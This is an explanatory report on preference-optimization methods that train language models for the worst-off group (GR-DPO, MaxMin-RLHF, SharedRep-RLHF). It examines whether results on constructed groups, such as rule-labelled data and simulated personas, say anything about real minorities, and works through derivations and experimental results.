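# Constructed groups as tests of group-robust preference optimization

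## How training for the worst-off group works

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The usual methods fit a single set of preferences to everyone's choices, so where people disagree, the result is close to what the majority prefers.

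Two methods from 2024 aim to serve people whom that pattern fits badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a model to do better on whichever group it currently fits worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate standard for each group and then train one model for the group that is doing worst by its own standard. Researchers often test such methods on groups they construct, such as a random half of the data, a "group" that always prefers the shorter answer, or a character played by another language model. We don't yet know whether a gain on these groups predicts any protection for an actual demographic minority or for people with unusual values. That question is hard to assess without knowing what each method computes and how it defines a minority.

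Ramesh and colleagues shortened their method's name to GRPO, but that abbreviation now usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) builds on that algorithm, and *GroupDPO* (2026) also uses "group" to mean a set of answers. In this report, a group always consists of people, or of whatever stands in for them.

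### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person, a rule or a model preferred. Each record holds a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To get a training signal out of such records, most methods borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a hidden score r, and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

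P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from preference data. Its training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), a quantity that shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then grades fresh answers from the language model, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm pushes the language model towards higher grades. The literature calls the language model at this stage the policy, π. The objective is:

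maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reference π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

This pipeline is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

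π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, so nobody can afford to compute it. But the equation also works in the other direction, as a formula for the reward that a given policy implies:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is β times the quantity

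h = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

which measures how much more the training has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one. The loss on a single comparison is then −log σ(βh), and minimising its average over the data is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Before training h is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. An average below that means the policy has moved with the recorded choices; an average above it means the policy has, on balance, moved against them.

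### What pooling does to a minority

If one group, 80% of the annotators, picks a prompt's warm answer over its blunt one nine times in ten, and the other 20% pick the blunt answer nine times in ten, the warm answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the pooled comparisons. A reward model that fits those data well scores the warm answer log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, higher than the blunt one. The difference would be 2.20 for the majority alone and −2.20 for the minority alone. The pooled difference matches neither group's, though it has the same sign as the majority's.

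Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, if group u supplies a share η(u) of the feedback and has choice probabilities p(u), the best single fit is the weighted average Σ η(u) p(u). This weighting occurs even though the reward model receives no group labels, because each group contributes to the loss in proportion to its data.

The policy step then amplifies the average preference. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy favours the warm one by odds of exp(1.05 / β) to one. With β = 1, the policy gives the warm answer 74% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 35,000 to one, so the trained model almost never gives the blunt answer, even though a fifth of the annotators mostly wanted it.

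All of this holds only if the model's input doesn't identify the group. A network that receives the group's name along with the prompt can hold a lead of +2.20 for one group and −2.20 for the other, so it doesn't have to average their preferences. Group robust preference optimization gives the model the group's name, while MaxMin-RLHF does not.

### Where the worst-group objective came from

Training for the worst-off group predates its use in preference optimization for language models. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that are accurate on average but fail on rare kinds of input. For one test, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3%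 accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background, since a network can classify most of the images correctly by using the background.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest group loss:

minimise over models the maximum over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss on group g. Sagawa and colleagues already worked with constructed groups, in the sense that they formed them by crossing the correct label with a background, a celebrity's recorded gender or the presence of a negation word.

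Changing the objective was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example. The training loss is then near zero for all groups, so the maximum group loss is as uninformative as the average. On a data set of celebrity faces, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, group DRO rose to 86.7% while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

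Sampling small groups more often, a simpler alternative, worked nearly as well as group DRO on the bird and face tasks. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. A group's size is not a reliable measure of its difficulty, so weights based on size can favor the wrong group or give the right one too much weight.

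In bird classification, each image has one correct label, so a good enough classifier could satisfy every group at once. When this objective is applied to people's preferences, two groups can prefer opposite answers from the same pair, and then no single ranking is right for both.

### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh and colleagues deal with that conflict by changing the prompt. They attach the group's identity g to it, as an index or a description in words, and write the result x ⊕ g. Each group has its own set of comparisons under its own labelled prompts, and therefore its own DPO loss:

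L(g) = average over group g of −log σ(βh(x ⊕ g, y⁺, y⁻))

The method minimises the largest of these. To get something an algorithm can work with, they rewrite the maximum as a choice of weights:

minimise over π the maximum over α of Σ α(g) L(g)

The weights α(g) are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals the largest loss when all the weight is on that group, so maximizing over the weights gives the same value as taking the worst group's loss. Training is then a two-player game in which the policy lowers the weighted loss and the weights shift toward groups with high loss. With the DPO loss, the method is called GR-DPO.

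One round of the algorithm runs as follows, for N comparisons in total of which N(g) come from group g.

1. Draw a group with probability N(g)/N, and draw one comparison from that group.
2. Compute the loss ℓ = −log σ(βh) on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N/N(g)), where η is the weight step.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the policy to reduce ℓ, scaled by α(g) · N/N(g).

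The paper's text gives the algorithm's loss as log σ(βh), without the minus sign. Implemented as written, this would shrink the weight of a badly fitted group and teach the policy to prefer rejected answers. The convergence proof assumes a non-negative loss, so the intended loss is clearly −log σ(βh).

The factor N/N(g) cancels the effect of group size. A group with 20% of the data comes up in a fifth of the draws, and each time its update counts five times as much. Ramesh and colleagues show that, in expectation, every group's weight grows at a rate that depends only on its average loss.

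Suppose two groups start with weight 0.5 each. The larger has 80% of the data and a loss that stays at 0.4, and the smaller has 20% of the data and a loss that stays at 0.9. A loss of 0.9 means the policy's implied probability for the answer the group chose is typically about 41%, compared with 67% for a loss of 0.4. If the weight step is 0.01, each time the small group comes up it adds 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.045 to the logarithm of its weight, and each time the large group comes up it adds 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.005. In 100 rounds the small group comes up about 20 times and adds 0.9 in total, while the large group comes up about 80 times and adds 0.4. The ratio of the weights is then exp(0.5), or about 1.65, so the small group holds 0.62 of the total weight.

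Plain DPO would give the smaller group a weight of 0.2 in training, equal to its share of the data. Correcting for group size alone would raise that weight to 0.5. Training for the worst-off group would raise it above 0.99 after 1,000 rounds if the losses stayed the same. In practice the losses change, because the extra weight is meant to lower the higher one, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

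The groups' losses may never become equal, however, because the lowest loss a policy can reach on a group depends on how much the group's members agree with each other. That minimum is about 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10 on a typical pair, and about 0.67 for one that splits 60 to 40. When a policy trains on both groups, the more divided one keeps the higher loss however well the policy fits it, and the group weights shift towards it indefinitely. A high loss can therefore mean either that the model neglects a group or that the group's label covers people who want different things.

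Ramesh and colleagues also build a variant on identity preference optimization (IPO), a loss that Azar and colleagues designed to fix a weakness of DPO. Most data sets record only one verdict on each pair, so the chosen answer appears to win every time. Under Bradley–Terry, that implies an infinite lead, and the penalty for leaving the reference model stops holding the policy back. IPO instead targets a finite lead, with the loss (h − 1/(2β))². The group version, GR-IPO, replaces L(g) with the average of this loss for each group. If the policy is linear in fixed features, the best policy for given weights solves a weighted regression, so no gradient steps are needed.

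The effect of a given weight step size depends on the loss. In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues set the step size to 0.5 for GR-DPO and 0.01 for GR-IPO. When they trained a language model with GR-IPO on survey answers from five countries, they set it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. That step is very small, but with β = 0.01 the IPO loss starts at 50², or 2,500, for every comparison. If two groups' losses differ by 500, a step of that size needs about 2,000 rounds to produce the shift that took 100 rounds in the example above. That is slow, though not negligible in a run of tens of thousands of rounds.

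Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the average policy over T rounds approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T, provided the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only the last layer of the network. The constant in the bound grows as the smallest group's share shrinks. The proof does not apply to the published version of their language-model experiment, which adjusts all layers using the fine-tuning technique LoRA.

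The paper acknowledges that improving results for the worst group often lowers them for the average or the best group. For people who mind that, it offers a mixed objective, (1 − χ) times an average of the group losses plus χ times the largest, but no rule for choosing χ. It also acknowledges that the method has little advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn, and that it requires knowing who belongs to which group. *TPO* (2026) proposes another robust version of DPO, with the stated goal of reliability across diverse user populations.

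### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that nobody has recorded the groups. Their method needs only the number of groups and a record of which annotator made which choices. It sorts the annotators by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and refitting the models to those guesses.

The algorithm begins with one reward model per group. For each annotator and each model, it multiplies together the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's recorded choices, then assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 (product 0.50) and the other gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 (product 0.02), the annotator is assigned to the first model. The assignment is "hard", meaning that each person belongs to exactly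 one group. Each reward model then retrains on the choices of the people assigned to it, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing.

The policy comes next. At each iteration the algorithm computes the average reward of the policy's current answers under every group's reward model, picks the group with the lowest, and makes one update towards that group's reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The usual penalty for leaving the reference model applies. The objective is

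maximise over π the minimum over groups u of the average of r(u; x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Chakraborty and colleagues take the principle from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should raise the position of whoever is worst off.

With the warm and blunt answers, this makes the updates alternate. An update towards the warm answer leaves the minority as the group with the lower reward, so the next update goes towards the blunt answer, and the policy stays near the point where the two rewards are equal. If each reward model gives 1.1 to its group's preferred answer and −1.1 to the other, the policy at that point chooses each answer with probability 0.5.

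The example also shows that which group counts as worst off can depend on a number that the preference data cannot supply. Bradley–Terry determines only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues note. If we add 3 to both of the minority's scores, the new reward model fits the minority's choices exactly as well as the old one. But the majority now always has the lower reward, so the max-min policy gives the warm answer every time. Developers commonly shift rewards to average zero for each prompt. This removes the arbitrary constant, but the comparison between groups then depends on that convention. GR-DPO avoids this particular problem because its loss contains only differences.

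The case for learning several reward models rests on what Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility theorem. In words: a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short, for a group with distinctive preferences, of the policy that would be best for that group, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the feedback gets smaller. The shortfall, or alignment gap, is the difference between the two policies when the group's own reward judges both. In symbols, for a group u with share η(u):

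gap(u) ≥ λ · ε² · (1 − η(u))² / (64 · β² · L · D²)

The printed theorem has ε and (1 − η(u)) without the squares, but its proof uses the squared distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own, so it supports the squared form. Neither factor exceeds one, so squaring them weakens the bound, but it stays above zero. The remaining letters are D, which caps the size of the features the reward model uses to compute its scores, λ, which measures how well the data cover those features, and L, which reflects how small the policy's probabilities can get.

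The term ε is based on the diversity between groups, which Chakraborty and colleagues define as the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the two groups' chances of picking the same one, so chances of 0.9 and 0.1 give a distance of 0.8. ε is group u's distance from a comparison group minus the largest distance of any other group from that comparison group. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, and ε is 0.8. Multiplying ε by 1 − η(u), which is 0.8 for the 20% minority, gives 0.64, the distance between the minority's 0.10 and the pooled 0.74. For the majority, the same calculation gives 0.16.

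Diversity in this sense measures how differently groups choose, not their size, their demographic make-up or how badly they have been treated. In the proof, "the minority" is the group farthest from the rest, and size enters separately through η(u). A group with 60% of the annotators would therefore be "the minority" if the other 40% consisted of two groups that mostly agreed with each other.

The theorem shows that one pooled reward cannot perfectly fit a distinctive group. This supports MaxMin-RLHF less clearly than the theorem's place in the paper suggests, because the max-min rule also trains a single policy. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, that policy must also fall short for at least one of them, though the rule changes how the shortfall is divided between them.

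### Two meanings of protection

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal example of such a conflict. There are two types of people and two answers, and each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. If the two types are equally common, every policy that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of one half, while a policy with access to each user's type can achieve 1.

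Change the proportions to 80 and 20, leave out the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the methods separate cleanly.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers for all, trained for the average | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Same answers for all, trained for the worst group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers that depend on the group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

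MaxMin-RLHF belongs in the middle row. Everyone receives the same answer, and the method protects the minority by giving its preferences more weight in that answer, which leaves the majority worse off. Group robust preference optimization belongs in the bottom row because the prompt includes the group's identity. The model can therefore protect the minority by giving it separate answers, and in this example nobody is worse off.

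"Protecting a minority" can therefore mean giving groups separate answers or giving them a shared one, and the two approaches differ in their requirements as well as their results. Separate answers need a group label at the time of use as well as in training. In the country experiment, every prompt opens with "Opinion of people in" and the name of a country. Someone has to supply that label, and a user who will not disclose a group, or whom the system places in the wrong one, gets the answer the model gives other people. A shared answer needs no label from the user, but it does need a defensible way to compare one group's reward with another's.

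The group label also changes the purpose of the worst-group objective. Ramesh and colleagues show that when prompts are labelled, applying the max-min rule to the policy step doesn't change the optimal policy. Each group has its own prompts, so the best policy for one group doesn't make the results worse for another. Groups conflict only because training is imperfect, since the network has limited capacity, one group has less data, or another is harder to learn. The conflict in GR-DPO is therefore over how much training favours each group, while in MaxMin-RLHF it is over which answer the model should give. Good scores for the two methods are evidence about different things, even on identical groups.

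Brodkey and colleagues also object to the worst-group objective as a standard for separate answers. Even when the largest group loss is small, some groups may not get close to the best they could have had. They propose comparing each group's utility with what it would get from its own best fixed distribution of answers, for all groups at once, including groups that overlap. Groups overlap in real populations because each person has an age, a sex and a nationality, whereas GR-DPO divides the data into groups that don't overlap. Splitting people by every combination of K attributes can produce up to 2^K groups, most with hardly any data.

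### Three minorities and three constructed groups

The word "minority" has so far referred to three kinds of group. A small group supplies few of the comparisons. A low-reward group is one for which the trained model currently does badly, as shown by either a high loss or a low score from the group's own reward model. A value minority consists of people whose judgments regularly differ from the majority's, whatever their age, sex or nationality.

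The group with the highest loss need not be the one harmed by pooling. A small group that agrees with everyone else is not harmed by pooling, while a group with half the data can have the highest loss because its members disagree among themselves. Worst-group training also cannot help a minority that the group labels do not pick out, such as a value minority spread evenly across age bands. Suppose that in every age band 80% of people like the warm answer and 20% the blunt one, in the proportions of the earlier example. Every band then chooses the warm answer 74% of the time. The bands have the same loss, apart from chance differences, so GR-DPO does not systematically shift weight between them, and the policy learns the pooled preference for every band.

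A real group is a set of people who gave their own judgments and share a recorded attribute. Its size, fit and values are already set, whereas the experimenter chooses them for a constructed group. There are three common ways to do this.

Groups made by splitting the data at random differ only by sampling noise. A worst-group method therefore has nothing to correct until the experimenter applies a different labelling rule to each group, for instance by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in one of them.

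A rule-labelled group has preferences that follow a fixed rule. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave 80% of the data to a group that prefers whichever film review a sentiment classifier rates as more positive, and 20% to a group that always prefers the shorter text. Ramesh and colleagues also simulated two rule-labelled groups, whose reward formulas weight the same features in opposite ways.

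A simulated persona is a language model that chooses answers as a described person would. For one group, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 choose answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and for another, answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate answers under sixteen descriptions that combined age, education, technical background and taste in writing.

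In the film-review experiment, the group that likes short texts is a minority in all three senses: it is small, it has distinctive preferences, and it is the one that does badly under a pooled reward. The group's boundary falls exactly where the preferences change, because the experimenters defined it that way.

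## The case for testing on constructed groups

Researchers who build such groups see that exact boundary as an advantage. They know which comparisons came from the minority, how large it is and what it prefers, because they set these before training. A real person's recorded choice can reflect a lasting taste, a lapse of attention or an unclear question, and it may have nothing to do with the person's age bracket.

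That knowledge matters most when a method fails. If worst-group training on survey data leaves a minority no better off, the cause may be the method, noisy labels, a group too small to learn from, or members who are no more alike than people picked at random. An experimenter can rule out the last three by giving the group a clear preference, labelling its comparisons without error and supplying as many as the method needs. If the method still can't improve the group's results, it seems unlikely to do better for people whose preferences are less clear and whose membership is uncertain.

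Failure on constructed groups counts against a method only if the groups meet the method's assumptions. A method that pools what groups have in common would fail on groups that share nothing, but that failure would be little evidence about its usefulness in a population where people agree on most things. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since the experimenter has set up the groups to favour the method.

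Control over the groups also lets researchers keep two sets of preferences fixed and reduce only the minority's share, from a half to a hundredth, until a method fails. Subsampling a survey can do part of this, but the number of minority respondents limits the range of shares it can test.

### Users made to order

The main defense of two large sets of simulated users is practical. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from a broad sample of people as the gold standard, but says that collecting them throughout a method's development is impractical or even impossible. It doesn't claim that its simulated users closely resemble people. It likens them to ImageNet, the collection of photographs that vision researchers long used to compare models. The paper argues that telling 120 breeds of dog apart, though not a realistic task, was hard enough that progress on it meant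 progress on real applications.

Their recipe starts from 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with answers from eight leading models of the time, so that the answers would differ more in taste than in quality. Ten existing reward models scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, w(1) to w(10), and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum

R(x, y) = Σ w(b) · r(b; x, y)

where r(b; x, y) is the score from reward model b. These are rule-labelled users, since a fixed formula settles every choice. Each new draw of weights makes a new user, and one parameter, α, controls how much the users disagree. With a very small α, nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, so the population splits into about ten camps. With a large α, everyone is close to the average.

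Zollo and colleagues avoided written personas partly because the personas disagreed too little. When one reward model scored answers on behalf of 500 personas, a single answer won a majority of votes on close to 90% of prompts. With the weighted users, a single answer won a majority on about half of prompts.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. The PRISM data set records how people from many countries rated answers from language models, but a new training method produces new answers, and those people aren't available to rate them. The same judges can therefore rate answers from two methods only if the judges are simulated.

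Castricato and colleagues built their judges by sampling attributes from the individual records of a US census survey and adding personality traits, core values and habits. GPT-4 removed inconsistent profiles and filled in the open-ended parts, which left 1,586 personas. For each comparison they drew a persona and a PRISM question independently, so that a model could not learn to guess opinions from the topics a type of person tends to raise. GPT-4 answered the question without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona's values. The data set records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When GPT-4 judged such pairs in character, it agreed with the recorded preference 96% of the time. The set has 317,200 comparisons, 200 for each persona, half for training and half for testing.

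They also asked 80 people to choose as one of 20 personas would. Agreement between their choices and GPT-4's, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. Since both the people and GPT-4 were playing a part, this tests whether GPT-4 interprets a profile as people do, not whether people who fit the profile would choose that way.

Privacy and cost are further reasons to test on constructed groups. Testing on real minorities requires recording people's religion, health or ethnicity alongside their judgments. *DeepPersona* (2025), which introduces a generator of very detailed personas, recommends these personas for stress tests that need no sensitive user data. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses language models with reader profiles to supply the preferences for training a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations, which avoids the cost of collecting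 preferences from people on a large scale.

Simulated users can also be a first stage before a human trial. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that represents each person's reward as a weighted mix of base rewards. With users simulated by language models, the method needed only five choices from a new user to beat a standard reward model. In a later trial with real users, its answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. The gain carried over to real users in this case, although the task was to please individuals rather than to protect the worst-off group.

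Some researchers who use personas make this argument less carefully. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 persona studies from leading AI venues, found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

### A simulation with known rewards

Ramesh and colleagues used no language model in their first experiments. A point in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, takes the place of the prompt, and eight actions numbered y = 0 to 7 take the place of the answers. A formula gives every action a true reward. Writing a for 1 + y/8, it works out as

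r = a · (cos πx₁ + cos πx₂) + (3/a) · (sin πx₁ + sin πx₂)

The simulation computes the reward as four features multiplied by four weights. For one group, the features are cosine, sine, cosine, sine and the weights are 1, 3, 1, 3. For the other, both lists are reversed, so the features are sine, cosine, sine, cosine and the weights are 3, 1, 3, 1. The two reversals cancel, so in the main version of the experiment both groups give every action the same reward. The groups conflict only because the policy has a single list of four weights to fit, and the list that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Group robust preference optimization addresses this sort of conflict.

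Suppose the policy compromises by setting every weight to 2. At the point (0.25, 0.25) it then ranks action 7 highest. Action 7 has a true reward of 4.914, which is 0.743 less than the 5.657 for action 0. Ramesh and colleagues average this shortfall over many points for each group and report the larger of the two averages as the maximum reward error. Nobody could calculate this error for human annotators, because their true rewards are unknown.

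Each run had 300 comparisons, in which the action with the higher reward always won, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They set up three scenarios:

- The groups differ in size, with 20% and 80% of the comparisons, but draw their pairs of actions in the same way.
- The groups are equal in size, but one is harder to learn because of how its pairs are drawn. Pairs of actions that are far apart in reward are typically easier to learn from.
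- The groups differ in both size and difficulty.

One of the baselines was importance weighting, which divides each comparison's loss by the size of its group. With 60 comparisons in one group and 240 in the other, each comparison from the small group counts four times as much, and the two groups have equal total influence. With 150 in each, every comparison has the same weight. The loss is then a constant multiple of the ordinary DPO or IPO loss, so the same policy minimizes both. The worst-group weights depend on the groups' losses, so they can still shift towards the harder group.

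The results matched that reasoning. GR-DPO and GR-IPO had lower worst-group loss and reward error than the baselines in all three scenarios. They outperformed importance weighting by a small margin when the groups differed only in size, and by a much larger margin when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

The appendix includes a stricter version in which both groups have the same features and only the weights are mirrored, so the groups really disagree. At (0.25, 0.25), the best action is 0 for one group and 7 for the other. The policy's input no longer identifies the group, so both groups get the same action. When the groups differed only in size, GR-IPO did exactly as well as importance weighting. When they differed in difficulty, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than the importance-weighted version, but a higher worst-group reward error than plain IPO. GR-DPO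 had the lowest reward error.

The GR-IPO result is a good argument for testing with known rewards. GR-IPO looked like an improvement on validation loss, which is the measure a developer with human data would have. Only the true rewards showed that its choices had become worse for the group it was meant to help.

### Short film reviews

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same idea to text. In 2024, they trained GPT-2, by then five years old, on IMDb film reviews. They then applied their two labelling rules, positive sentiment for the 80% majority and brevity for the 20% minority.

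They first ran the ordinary pipeline, with a single reward model for the pooled data. The policy wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. After MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were both positive and short. They scored the reviews with the same rules that had produced the labels, so they didn't need a human judge or have to guess what either group would have liked.

The two wishes were compatible, however. In the preference data, the minority's preferred and rejected texts hardly differed in sentiment, and the majority's hardly differed in length. A short, cheerful review therefore satisfies both groups without compromise. The experiment shows that training on one pooled reward can neglect a group's wish even when meeting it would have done the majority little harm. Chakraborty and colleagues added a small navigation task in which a delivery vehicle on a grid serves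 two groups of recipients. Their max-min route served both groups, whereas a route planned for one group did not.

### Six instructions to GPT-4

For their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the rules with simulated personas. The personas' opposing preferences come from *Personalized Soups* (2023), which proposed training a separate model for each preference and merging their parameters to suit a given user. GPT-4 acted as the annotators, following one instruction for each group. Every instruction begins "Generate/Choose a response" and continues as follows.

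| Pair | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| P1, expertise | "that can be easily understood by an elementary school student" | "that only a PhD Student in that specific field could understand" |
| P2, detail | "that is concise and to the point, without being verbose" | "that is very informative, without missing any background information" |
| P3, manner | "that is friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend" | "(that answers) in an unfriendly manner" |

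Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers trained Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023. They first checked whether MaxMin-RLHF could find the groups without being told who belonged to which. After four rounds of sorting, it had placed every user correctly for all three pairs. This check is possible only when each user's true group is known. The test was also a favourable case, because all the users in a group worked from the same instruction.

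They then trained a single reward model on P1 while changing the ratio of group A to group B users, and measured how often it picked the answer each group preferred.

| Ratio of users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

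At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is below chance. About three-quarters of the drop in accuracy had already happened at 2:1, as one would expect from the arithmetic of pooling.

The overall figure weights the two groups' accuracies equally. Most developers would instead test on data with the same mix as their training data. At 10:1, that gives (10 × 0.716 + 0.420) / 11, or 0.689, which is close to the 0.686 for equal groups. They would have seen almost no change, even though accuracy for the minority fell from 0.704 to 0.420.

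The last step was to train policies and have GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, judging from each group's point of view. These are the win rates, in per cent. The ratios refer to policies that used a single reward model.

| Policy | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
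| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

At 10:1, the minority's win rate is about 45% for all three pairs, so the minority would have been better off with the model before this training. MaxMin-RLHF keeps both groups above 54%.

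The comparison in the table is less even than it looks. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the original training data as evenly split between the groups, and they appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on that version, while most of the single-reward policies had skewed data. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for group B and below 2 points each time for group A. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, so most of these differences mean little individually, though all six favor MaxMin-RLHF. The experiment is good evidence that a single reward model fails a small minority, and weaker evidence that MaxMin-RLHF does much better on the same data. It does not show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority is small.

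### Shrinking the minority

Another team could fill that gap because the film-review recipe is public and mechanical. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority's results came near the majority's only when it made up roughly 20% of the data.

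The cause is the step before the max-min rule, in which MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has 100 to learn from. The statistical bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Training may then optimize the policy for a reward that represents the minority's preferences poorly.

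Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, which assumes that groups have some traits in common. It learns a shared set of K traits from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own mixture of them:

θ(u) = B · w(u)

Here θ(u) holds the parameters of group u's reward, B describes the shared traits and w(u) is the group's mixture. The policy step still favours the group with the lowest reward. Their theory gives every group an error bound that depends on the size of the whole data set. This bound seems too optimistic for a group that shares nothing with the others, since only its own comparisons carry information about its tastes.

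Their main tests combine a random partition with scoring rules. For the film reviews, they split the data at random into a majority and a minority and gave each group a scoring formula. The majority's score depends only on brevity, while the minority's is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In each pair, the answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. This partly reverses the groups' roles from the 2024 experiment. Both groups also like short texts, which suits SharedRep-RLHF by design.

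The second task uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both groups base 20% of the score on whether the answer is correct. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, and the minority to elaborate, Socratic reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score as its share of the data changes. A policy trained with the true scores reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

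| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

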